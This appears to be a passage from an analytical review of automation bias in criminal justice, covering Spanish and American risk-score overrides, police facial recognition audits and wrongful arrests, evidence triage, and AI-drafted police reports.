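These rates measure different things. An American judge departs from a recommendation about what to do. She can accept that a defendant is a high risk and still release him, because the law tells her to consider other things as well. A Spanish officer departs from the risk rating itself, which requires deciding that the risk is higher than the system calculated. The officer has fewer grounds for disagreeing, so departures should be rarer even if the officer thinks just as independently as the judge.

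Officers cannot lower VioGén ratings, so the share they change understates how often they disagree. Suppose they disagreed with 30% of ratings, the same share of Dane County decisions that differed from the hidden recommendations, and thought half of those ratings were too low. They would raise 15% of all ratings and leave 85% unchanged, including the 15% they thought were too high. Even then, they would raise three times as many ratings as they actually do.

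Some disagreement may also go unrecorded because officials act on it before the system calculates a score. An officer who believes that a woman is in serious danger can answer doubtful questions on the form in a way that raises the score, and then has no need to override the result. Staff who supply RisCanvi's ratings can do the same. Judges cannot do this with the PSA, because clerks calculate it from records. A low override rate in Spain could therefore mean that officials have already built their opinion into the score, or that they accept it without scrutiny. To tell which, researchers would have to collect the officer's own rating before the form produces a result.

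### Why institutional design matters

Even allowing for all this, Spanish officials probably defer to risk scores more than American judges do. One plausible reason is that the two systems assign work and responsibility differently.

Overriding the tool takes more effort for police officers than for judges. A judge has to issue an order in every case, and ordering something different from the recommendation takes no more work. A police officer can leave the rating as it is. Changing it means extra work now and possibly more protection duties later, for a force with tens of thousands of open cases.

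An officer who leaves a low rating alone can say that he followed the procedure if the woman is later attacked, but if he raises the ratings of many women who are never attacked, his superiors may ask why he is using up patrols. A wrongly low rating does far more harm than a wrongly high one, but that harm is rarer and easier to attribute to the system. Judges are used to answering for their own decisions, and when the commissioner in Dane County asked someone to justify a departure, it was usually a lawyer.

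Wisconsin law gives the court a list of factors to consider, and the risk score is optional advice about some of them, so a judge who rejects a recommendation is exercising her ordinary discretion. In Spain the risk rating is the official result of the procedure, and anyone who rejects it is correcting that result.

Judges can override a risk score without much other information, as those in Utah did. Such information may matter more to whether the override is right. A police officer who has met the victim knows things that no form records, and VioGén's rule lets him use that knowledge when it suggests she is in danger. The rule also makes sense because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a murder. But it protects only women whose officers actively disagree with the rating. Automation bias here is an omission error, in which an officer sees a low rating and does not look for a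 threat that the rating does not reflect.

No one has published a figure for how often that happens. Counting the women attacked after a low rating would not be enough, because some attacks will follow even when a low risk was calculated well. It would be more useful to compare officers who see the rating before forming a view with officers who see it afterwards, as the American trials did with visible and hidden scores. This comparison could be run on Spain's system, which is very large.

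### Testing the claim that judges do not over-rely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges and should calm fears about automation bias. The first claim is mostly right for American judges using bail and sentencing scores. In two randomised trials, seeing the score changed the agreement rate by about six percentage points, and in Virginia the score's influence declined. These findings contradict the expectation that judges would rubber-stamp the scores.

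But even a small effect on decisions can be too large if the score is poor, as the one in Dane County may have been. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode the algorithm, and may have relied on it too little in some cases and too much in others.

The best test would use scores that are wrong because someone entered incorrect data, such as another person's conviction, because that error can be proved on the day of the hearing, before anyone can know whether the forecast is right. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites press investigations of cases in which record-keeping errors contributed to the denial of parole, despite the prisoners' substantial progress. These cases show that officials can accept a faulty assessment even when other evidence points the other way, but not how often they do. A court could find out by auditing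 a sample of its printouts and checking what judges did with the faulty ones, which none of the trials has done.

The review also covers less than its conclusion may suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, and most of their evidence is American. They cover bail, sentencing and parole, but not police systems such as Spain's VioGén. Based on the limited figures available, the over-reliance they did not find seems most likely to appear in Spain.

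### Evidence of guilt

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude software that evaluates evidence, and there are good reasons not to extend their conclusion to it. A risk score is a forecast, and everyone in the courtroom knows that forecasts can fail. A face match is a claim about the past, that the defendant was the man on the video. A judge can set aside a risk score for reasons of policy or mercy, but she can reject a face match only on the ground that it is wrong.

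Risk scores are also visibly mediocre. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge who overrides such a tool is often right to trust her own knowledge of the case. Face search software performs much better in tests, so detectives and judges have more reason to defer to it.

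Bail judges had been predicting defendants' behaviour for generations before risk scores were introduced, so they had habits and opinions to weigh against a score. They also received the score openly, and in Dane County a defence lawyer was present with the same printout. By contrast, a facial recognition match may reach a judge as one sentence in an officer's sworn statement, or not at all.

Investigators can sometimes prove that a match used as evidence of guilt is wrong before anyone is convicted, but judges have no equivalent way to correct a risk score. The courtroom studies can't show whether police try to disprove matches.

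## Audits and case reports of police facial recognition

Most evidence on whether police try to disprove face matches comes from inspectors, regulators, journalists and the lawyers of people who were wrongly arrested. They can examine what officers did in real investigations, but they depend on the records police keep and the mistakes that come to light. They are therefore much better at showing that over-reliance happens than how often.

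### Inspections in England and Wales

HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, published its inspection of retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. In a retrospective search, police compare a picture from a past crime with photographs on file. After tests found bias in the search software, the Home Office asked HMICFRS to examine whether police training and working practices protected the public from that bias. Police were confident that they did, according to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID*.

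UK police inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Others did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

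An investigator who thinks a match is evidence will give it too much weight, but perhaps only because nobody told her it isn't. Training could fix that. It is less likely to help an investigator who knows a match isn't evidence and still doesn't check it. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could fail, and most still followed its wrong instructions.

Some users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. When the probe image is poor, the software and the person checking its results tend to fail on the same searches.

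UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), CaraComp's account of the inspection. CaraComp sells face comparison software. POST gives 252,798 searches for 2024. The inspectorate may have caused part of the growth, since it urged forces to use the technology more in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. With so many searches, "a small number of cases" could mean a handful of bad decisions or a few among the files that inspectors happened to see.

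Inspectors also found that police did not always log their use of the software. This weakens the rest of the inspection, because unlogged searches could not be reviewed. If investigators who use the software carelessly are also less likely to log their searches, the logged searches will make police practice look better than it is.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has audited some of the same practices. Its 2025 audit of South Wales and Gwent police covered both live and retrospective use and found a high level of assurance (ICO, 2025). It then audited the Essex and Leicestershire forces, examining retrospective searches at Leicestershire. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) reports both good practice and room for improvement.

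By August 2026 the results were mixed. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* describes gaps in oversight, training, record-keeping and the sourcing of images. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance across the five forces audited was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. One likely reason is that live cameras have attracted most of the protests and litigation, while retrospective searches happen out of public view.

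These audits measure compliance with data protection law, which is only loosely connected to automation bias. A force can keep excellent records of who ran each search and still employ detectives who believe every result. The audits are relevant here mainly because a force without records or training cannot tell whether its detectives are this credulous.

### Operators watched at work in London

Inspectors usually review officers' decisions afterwards, but Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers make them. Their independent study, published in 2019, covered six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. In these trials, cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to stop anyone the system flagged.

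The researchers could analyse 42 alerts. Operators dismissed 16 of them as not credible and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 had been matched incorrectly and eight correctly.

Operators rejected 16 alerts, so they didn't simply defer to the system. But even if all 16 were wrong, they let through the other 14 of the 30 wrong alerts. Fussey and Murray described a presumption that officers would intervene when the system raised an alert.

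That presumption is easier to defend for a street stop than for an arrest. An officer who asks a man for identification is checking the match, and a mistake usually means a few unpleasant minutes for the man. That 64% of these stops were mistaken doesn't show that 64% of face-match arrests are. The software was also older than today's. The more useful finding is that the people reviewing the alerts accepted about half of the wrong ones, even though their job at that moment was to judge them. Without a comparison group that saw no alerts, we can't tell how much of this was deference to the software.

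Bot Mutiny reports that Fussey, who later advised police on facial recognition, said the 2026 inspection also contains examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks.

### American police records

On 17 November 2026, New York's police inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the NYPD's facial recognition searches. According to The Chief, investigators found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but that its facial recognition policies and procedures had weaknesses, including gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

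The NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, and about a third of them (more than 8,000) went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Patch. The police present this review as one of their main safeguards. The figure doesn't show that thousands of wrong names reached detectives, because many searches produce no usable candidate and a supervisor might have approved the same mistakes.

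Investigators also broke the department's policy by searching with photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for the suspect. These searches find people who look like the celebrity. An operator can still correct for this by comparing the candidates with the original picture of the suspect, but investigators use a stand-in because that picture is poor.

The broadest evidence on what police do after a face match comes from a January 2025 Washington Post report on 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to show how officers had used the matches. Fifteen departments had arrested people without independent evidence connecting the suspects to the crime, and most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. In one police report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

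The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so a department that made one such arrest in 500 counts the same as one that did it every week. Many departments keep no detailed records or won't release them, and there is no particular reason to think they are more careful. Not all of these arrests were mistakes. If the software is good, most of the people arrested on an uncorroborated match may well have been guilty. The figure shows that officers often skip corroboration, but how much harm this does depends on how many wrong matches they receive.

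### Four wrongful arrests

**Robert Williams, Detroit.** In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop. The shop's loss-prevention firm gave police the security footage, and in March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a state database for matches to a still from it. One of the results was an old driving licence photograph of Williams. By his account it was only the ninth-best match, and the examiner chose it from the list. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

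A detective then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed the lineup to an employee of the loss-prevention firm, who had seen the thief only in the footage. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his house in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it, and one of the detectives said that the computer must have got it wrong.

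The detectives could have learned this months earlier by visiting him. They could also have asked where he was at the time of the theft. He had posted a video from his car that evening, on his way home from work.

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. A neighbouring police department ran a face search, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective looked at her driving licence photo and social media and concluded she was the woman in the bank's pictures. According to press reports, nobody from the Fargo police phoned her.

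Officers arrested her at home in July. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before being taken to North Dakota, and Fargo police first interviewed her in December. Her lawyer had obtained bank records showing her making ordinary purchases in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, when the frauds took place. Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve.

The police were investigating a bank fraud and had every reason to be familiar with bank records. They could have asked for the woman's records before they arrested her, or afterwards, when she was in jail and checking the match was urgent. Her jailers had no part in the investigation, and for most of her time in jail the people who could check the match were in another state.

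**Alvi Choudhury, Southampton.** In January 2026 police arrested Choudhury, a software engineer, at his parents' home over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. He told the Guardian that he had never been to Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police had run an image of the burglar through facial recognition software, which returned a custody photograph of Choudhury. The photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

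When he saw the footage, he thought the burglar looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin and no beard. The investigating officers had the same footage, and the force said they had made their own visual assessment after the match and decided he was the man. A difference in facial hair proves little, but it should have prompted someone to ask where he had been on the day of the burglary before sending officers to his door.

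New York police arrested **Trevis Williams** in a public lewdness case, although he was eight inches taller than the suspect. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) cites police records showing that one police unit searched for the suspect's face and found no match, and that another unit then supplied one. The victim picked Williams from an array of photographs, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). Photographs of faces don't show height, so she could not notice the most obvious discrepancy.

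Officers arrested a man and held him for two days. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, told The Chief that the prosecution continued even after the defence gave the district attorney's office evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

Investigators should also have considered the first unit's failure to find a match. If police keep searching until some system or operator produces a name, they raise the chance of getting a wrong one. Suppose the suspect is not on file and each search has a 10% chance of producing a convincing lookalike. Three independent searches then have a 27% chance of producing at least one. A detective who sees only the search that produced a name cannot allow for this.

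### What the judges knew

American police usually need a judge's warrant to arrest someone at home. In principle the judge is an independent check with no stake in solving the case, but the judge hears only from the police.

The warrant application in Robert Williams's case relied on the face match and the lineup. According to his lawsuit, it left out the poor quality of the still and the fact that the woman who picked him had never seen the thief. She had compared the lineup photographs with the same poor footage that the software had searched, but to the magistrate it must have looked as though she and the software had identified Williams independently.

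In the Fargo case, the detective wrote that Lipps appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour. A judge could easily take this for a trained officer's independent opinion. But the detective made the comparison after the software had identified her, and the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that people need less resemblance to judge that two faces belong to the same person once somebody has labelled them a match. A judge could discover this only by asking what the detective knew when he compared the pictures.

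Judges sometimes don't know that police ran a facial recognition search. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers often obscured their use of the software, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A warning about automation bias wouldn't help a judge who signs a warrant based on that phrase, because she doesn't know that software was used.

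Disclosing a facial recognition match causes its own problems if the disclosure includes a similarity score. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, reported a 93% match for a man they arrested in 2024 over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant. He lived about 300 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the charges. A judge who reads "93% match" will probably mistake the score for a 93% chance that police have the right man.

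A judge needs to know how likely a match is to be right, which depends on facts that are rarely in the application. Suppose the database contains the culprit and ten innocent people whom neither the software nor the operator can distinguish from him in a blurred still. A match then has a one in eleven chance of being right, however high the score. If the culprit isn't in the database, the match is always wrong. With a sharp picture, there may be no lookalikes, and a match could be nearly conclusive. The still is therefore probably the most useful thing a judge can ask to see, and checking its quality takes only a few seconds.

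A defendant can later challenge a warrant on the ground that the police misled the judge. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 US Supreme Court decision, he has to show that an officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant would have failed without it. Lower courts apply similar reasoning to omissions. Knowledge or recklessness is hard to prove against a detective who sincerely believed the match, especially if the software fully convinced him.

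Many arrests involve no warrant. Police in England can arrest someone without one if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person and the arrest is necessary, so no judge reviewed the match before they arrested Choudhury. American police can also arrest people in public without a warrant if they have probable cause, and a judge then reviews the arrest, normally within 48 hours. In these cases, the detective is the last person who can catch a wrong match before the suspect spends a night in a cell.

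### Deference to the machine, or poor detective work

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. This is the usual defence of facial recognition, and it has some merit, because all these suspects would have gone free much sooner if a detective had done routine work.

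British police do a lot of poor investigative work that software didn't cause. In September 2026 HMICFRS reported that none of the 13 forces it had assessed so far under its new regime was good at investigating crime. Four were adequate, seven required improvement and two were inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). If investigators follow up witness statements and fingerprints as badly as they follow up face matches, their poor handling of face matches isn't automation bias.

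Haste is the least convincing explanation, at least if it means that investigators had too few days to check the match. Ten months passed between the search that matched Robert Williams and his arrest, and Lipps was in jail for five months before anyone interviewed her. A lack of attention is more plausible. A detective with a full caseload has little to gain from investigating a watch theft further once a match lets her treat it as solved. But this is hard to distinguish from complacency, which the laboratory studies suggest is likely in people with competing tasks.

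Poor training explains part of what HMICFRS found, but it can't explain all of it. The detective in the Robert Williams case received a report that plainly stated the match was not probable cause. NYPD policy contains a similar warning.

Tunnel vision, the tendency of investigators to settle on a suspect and notice mainly the evidence that fits, is much older than facial recognition. It probably explains the later stages of Trevis Williams's case better than automation bias does, because by then the victim had picked him out, and prosecutors often stand by such a witness even when no software was involved. The two biases can also work in sequence, with the software supplying a name and tunnel vision then making investigators less likely to notice evidence that the person is innocent.

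Case reports alone probably cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each describes only what one set of officers did with one machine's suggestion.

An inspectorate could learn more by sampling both face matches and other leads, such as tips from the public, and counting the checks detectives made on each before an arrest.

Two pieces of evidence point to mistaken beliefs about the software itself, which general sloppiness wouldn't produce. Some investigators in the HMICFRS inspection believed that a search result was evidence, and an officer in the Washington Post's records wrote of a "100% match".

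Checking face matches as carefully as other leads may not be enough. A witness's tip usually names someone connected to the victim, the place or the crime, while a face search can return anyone on file. Fargo police would probably never have suspected a woman in Tennessee without the software. Checking habits that work tolerably well for suspects with some other link to the crime will miss more mistakes when the only link is a face match.

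### Why known cases do not give an error rate

Campaigners cite the wrongful arrests as proof that the technology is dangerous, and police point out how few there are among hundreds of thousands of searches. Neither argument works without more information. To find out how often people fail to catch the software's mistakes, we would need this fraction:

*share of wrong matches acted on = arrests on wrong matches ÷ wrong matches that reached an investigator*

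Nobody knows how many people police facial recognition has misidentified. According to CaraComp, the Innocence Project counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. But according to The Chief, the Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests in New York over five years, and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports three misidentifications in Detroit, which makes ten cases in two cities. The organisations presumably have different standards for confirming a case, and none of them can count people who never learned that a face search led to their arrest.

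The known cases are unusual because the suspects had strong evidence of their innocence. Lipps had bank records, Robert Williams had a video, and Trevis Williams was far too tall to be the culprit. An innocent person who looks like the culprit and was home alone on the night of the crime may accept a plea bargain, and the case is then recorded as a success for the software. In December 2025, the month before police arrested Choudhury, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said it was "more by luck than design" that bias in the British system had caused no known harm, according to DIGIT.

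The denominator is no more reliable. Police forces that publish figures report the number of searches, and they don't agree on what counts as a match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in Scotland, or 2%. The HMICFRS inspection gives 74%. The gap probably reflects different definitions of a match, since the larger figure counts every search that returned at least one possible match, and software that lists the most similar faces on file often returns at least one.

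Applied to the 291,341 British searches, the 74% rate gives about 215,600 matches and the Scottish rate gives about 5,900. Ten wrongful arrests would be one in 21,560 matches by the first count and one in 590 by the second. Even the Scottish figure is unusual, since Computer Weekly reported that Scottish police held almost no data on their use of the technology. The number of people a search covers is also unclear, because many of the roughly 16 million searchable custody images are duplicates.

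Estimates for New York vary widely with the assumptions behind them. If the NYPD ran 26,000 searches a year for five years, Legal Aid's seven cases amount to about one in 18,600 of the 130,000 searches. But most searches don't end in an arrest, and Legal Aid doesn't see every mistake. The table shows the share of face-match arrests that would be wrongful under different assumptions, all of them guesses.

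| | One search in 10 leads to an arrest | One search in 100 leads to an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Aid has seen every wrongful arrest | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Legal Aid has seen one wrongful arrest in 10 | 0.5% | 5.4% |

The highest figure, 5.4%, is about 100 times the lowest, 0.05%, and nothing in the public record rules out either. Face matches would be among the more reliable reasons for an arrest at the lowest figure, but scandalously unreliable at the highest.

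Bot Mutiny describes a trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia in which cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, leading to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, which sounds very accurate. But an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. If each arrest came from a separate correct alert and there were no other alerts, about one alert in 15 was wrong. Civil Liberties Australia has disputed how the police calculated their error rate.

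A fall in known cases is equally hard to interpret. Detroit tightened its rules after the lawsuits, and its police used face recognition only nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023. Even if none of those searches led to a wrongful arrest, that would be compatible with a true rate as high as 28% per search. The new rules may have made detectives more careful, but fewer searches would have reduced wrongful arrests anyway.

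All these counts leave out omission errors, in which a search fails to return the culprit and a detective drops a good suspect as a result. The crime goes unsolved, but there is no wrongful arrest to prompt a lawsuit or news report. The counts also leave out innocent people cleared by a correct match and culprits whom police would not have found otherwise. A fair judgement of the technology would have to include both.

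Police could collect most of the missing data. For each search, a force would record whether an operator proposed a candidate, what the investigator checked before acting, and how the case ended. It would also need to reinvestigate a random sample of matches, including some that ended in guilty pleas, because otherwise it would learn only about the errors that suspects proved. That would give a rate of wrongful arrests. To attribute those arrests to automation bias, researchers would still need to know how often detectives arrest the wrong person on similarly strong leads from people.

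## Generated reports, case summaries and automated triage of evidence

A detective may have to check dozens of claims in a generated report, compared with one for a face match. Software that sorts the contents of a seized phone determines which messages the detective reads. The most useful evidence on generated text comes from two experiments on police reports, official inquiries into one English police force and a survey of American judges. The most useful evidence on triage comes mostly from older studies that did not involve AI.

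### Triage and the unread pile

Phones and computers often hold more messages and pictures than anyone can read before a trial, so police use software to choose what to look at first. To find known images of child abuse, the software calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, for every file and compares it with hashes from earlier cases. Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before, so other software estimates how likely each remaining picture is to show abuse. Keyword searches or language models pick out messages, and similar tools can rank incoming tips. British police plan to do more of this. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with the software company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse data from phones.

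Investigators who open only the items that triage software flags see its false alarms but not its misses. An investigator who opens a flagged holiday photo can see that it is harmless, but a threatening message that the software missed stays among thousands that nobody opens. She may therefore come to think that the software flags too much, even while it is missing evidence.

Suppose a phone holds 50,000 messages, of which 100 matter to the case. The software flags 1,000 messages, including 80 of the important ones. The investigator reads all 1,000 and discards 920. The 20 that the software missed are among the other 49,000. If she reads 500 of those at random, she has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 20. To have a 95% chance, she would need to read about 6,800. Testing the software on phones whose contents the police already know is more practical, though the software may do worse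 on a phone full of unfamiliar slang.

In a test that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, lawyers used a computer to search about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%. Today's software should miss far less, but an investigator still can't judge the miss rate from the documents she has read.

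In the 2026 mammogram study, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the tool failed to mark than they had found unaided, even though they could see the whole image. An investigator who reads only flagged messages never sees the ones the software missed, so her skill can't help her find them. She shows automation bias if she treats "the software flagged nothing" as "there is nothing there", and closes the case or tells prosecutors that the phone contains nothing relevant. Reading only the flagged messages isn't automation bias in itself, because nobody can read everything.

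Automated triage can miss an image of a child who is still being abused. Software set up to find threats or drug deals also may not flag a message that is evidence of the suspect's innocence. In 2017 a London rape prosecution collapsed after the barrister for the defendant, Liam Allan, read messages from the complainant's phone that police had not disclosed. That was a human failure, but it shows that such an omission comes to light only if someone with a reason to look for the missing evidence gets hold of the full data.

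People also miss things when they search a device themselves. In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror published an experiment in which 53 digital forensic examiners analysed the same evidence file after receiving different background information about the case. Those given information suggesting that the suspect was innocent reported the fewest traces of evidence. Examiners given the same information also differed considerably in what they found.

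The experiment measured contextual bias, and its groups were small, but it matters for triage because the software's output could also act as background information. An examiner who receives a laptop marked "low priority" may search it less thoroughly, find little, and seem to confirm the rating, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also shows that an unaided examiner is an imperfect standard for judging software, since two examiners may disagree about what is on the same disk.

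### From body camera to police report

Draft One, made by the body-camera maker Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of an officer's camera. The software transcribes the recording, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a narrative. The officer then corrects the draft, adds what is missing and signs it, and a supervisor decides whether to approve it.

Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. The report would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write, but Draft One produced a draft in eight seconds.

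The draft depends on what the microphone picks up. If a suspect silently drops a bag behind a wall, the draft will omit this unless someone mentions it aloud. Background noise can also get into the draft. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* mentions a report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby.

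Plausible errors in AI-written police reports are more dangerous than absurd ones because reviewers are less likely to notice them. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The officer who wrote it should have noticed the error, but a supervisor or judge might not have. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official record of an incident. They also influence arrests, detention and plea bargains.

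### Why prose is harder to check than a match

A face search operator can compare two photographs and often has a similarity score, though the score may be misleading. A generated report has no score for each sentence, and the sentence about the frog is as fluent as the one about the suspect's car. Clumsy or vague passages in a report written by a person can be a sign that the writer was unsure, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

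The errors may also be anywhere in the text. A supervisor who rejects a wrong face match has dealt with the whole problem, but an officer who corrects one wrong sentence may leave another. If he has an 80% chance of catching each error and the draft contains three, he has only a 51% chance of catching them all (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Finding one or two may even make him feel that he has checked the draft properly.

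An officer would have to replay the recording to verify the whole draft, which could take longer than writing the report unaided. Most officers will probably compare the draft with what they remember instead, but reading it can change what they remember. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people who read a misleading account of an event may later remember the account's false details as things they saw. The airline pilots who remembered cues that never appeared in the simulator made a similar mistake.

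Gilmore's draft included a fact he didn't remember hearing. If the microphone recorded it correctly, the software improved the report. But Gilmore couldn't check it against his memory, and if he testifies a year later, he may not know whether he is remembering the search or the draft. The risk is greater for things the camera couldn't record, such as why he found someone suspicious. A court may need to know what he was thinking before he acted, and a smooth narrative written from the audio could replace his own account.

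### Trials of AI-drafted reports

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. KQED reported in 2024 that the police chief of East Palo Alto, California, whose department was short eight of its 36 officers, hoped Draft One would let the rest spend more time on the streets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some vendors have claimed that their tools cut the time spent on reports by 80% to 90%. For a report like Gilmore's, that would leave three to nine minutes to check a draft based on nearly an hour of audio.

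Trials have not found savings on that scale. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, those written with AI took about as long as those written without it, but 48% of the officers who had used the tool said afterwards that it saved them time. Anchorage's police stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial because the savings were not significant, according to Alaska Public Media (2024). Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

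Officers may have spent the saved time checking their drafts, which would guard against automation bias, but the result would be the same if they spent it rewriting awkward sentences or adding what the microphone had missed. The Manchester trial measured speed, so it can't show how many of the software's mistakes the officers caught.

A later experiment by Adams et al. tested whether experienced supervisors could tell which reports came from Draft One. Ninety-two officers, ranked sergeant or above and with an average of about 22 years' experience of approving reports, completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The supervisors did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

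The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. This result is too fragile to support the ACLU's conclusion that experienced managers aren't fooled by the AI's authoritative style. It is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but accuracy was one of six qualities they rated. If there were no real differences and the six ratings were independent, there would be about a 21% chance of at least one result this strong. There was no reliable difference in overall quality.

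Adams et al. add that all six of their estimates for separate qualities favoured the reports written without AI. A supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so the six estimates aren't independent. Chance alone would therefore make all six agree, in either direction, more often than the roughly 3% of the time expected from six coin tosses. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recording.

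Supervisors approved about 22% of each kind of report and would have sent back the rest. Although they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, they didn't send them back more often. If they evaluated each report about equally often, only around 88 evaluations were of AI-assisted reports, so a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

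This experiment could not show automation bias among the supervisors, because they didn't know a machine was involved. If an error came from the software, the officer who edited the draft was the one who had trusted it too much. By the time a supervisor, prosecutor or judge reads the report, it is a police officer's word, and people trust it for that reason.

### Keeping the first draft

Some American states now require police to disclose when they have used AI in a report. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and a statement that the author has checked the report for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the officer to sign the report and police to keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Police must keep the first draft for as long as the final report.

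The retention rule is the most useful for studying automation bias. Researchers could compare the first draft with the recording to count the software's errors, then see how many remained in the final report after the officer's editing. A defence lawyer who finds an error and has only the final report can't tell whether the software or the officer introduced it. Draft One, as sold in 2025, did not keep its first drafts, so departments were losing the evidence needed for these checks.

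The important figure is the share of a draft's wrong statements that the officer corrected. The amount of editing, like an override rate, would be hard to interpret on its own, because an officer who changes two words may have received an excellent draft or may not have read it.

Disclosure laws also depend on officers using AI openly. AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* describes police use of AI that bypassed all the disclaimers and audit trails. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration enforcement in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis described footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it for a report narrative. A model given so little information has to invent most of the narrative, and an agent who provides so little probably doesn't plan to check the result closely.

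### The football match that never happened

In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should attend a match at Aston Villa. On 24 October the force gave the group a written report that mentioned a recent match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. On the date in the report, 9 November 2023, West Ham played a European home match against the Greek club Olympiacos.

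The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Six days later he corrected this in a letter, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The main public accounts are a letter by the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). According to the committee, the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and staff did not initially tell Guildford about it.

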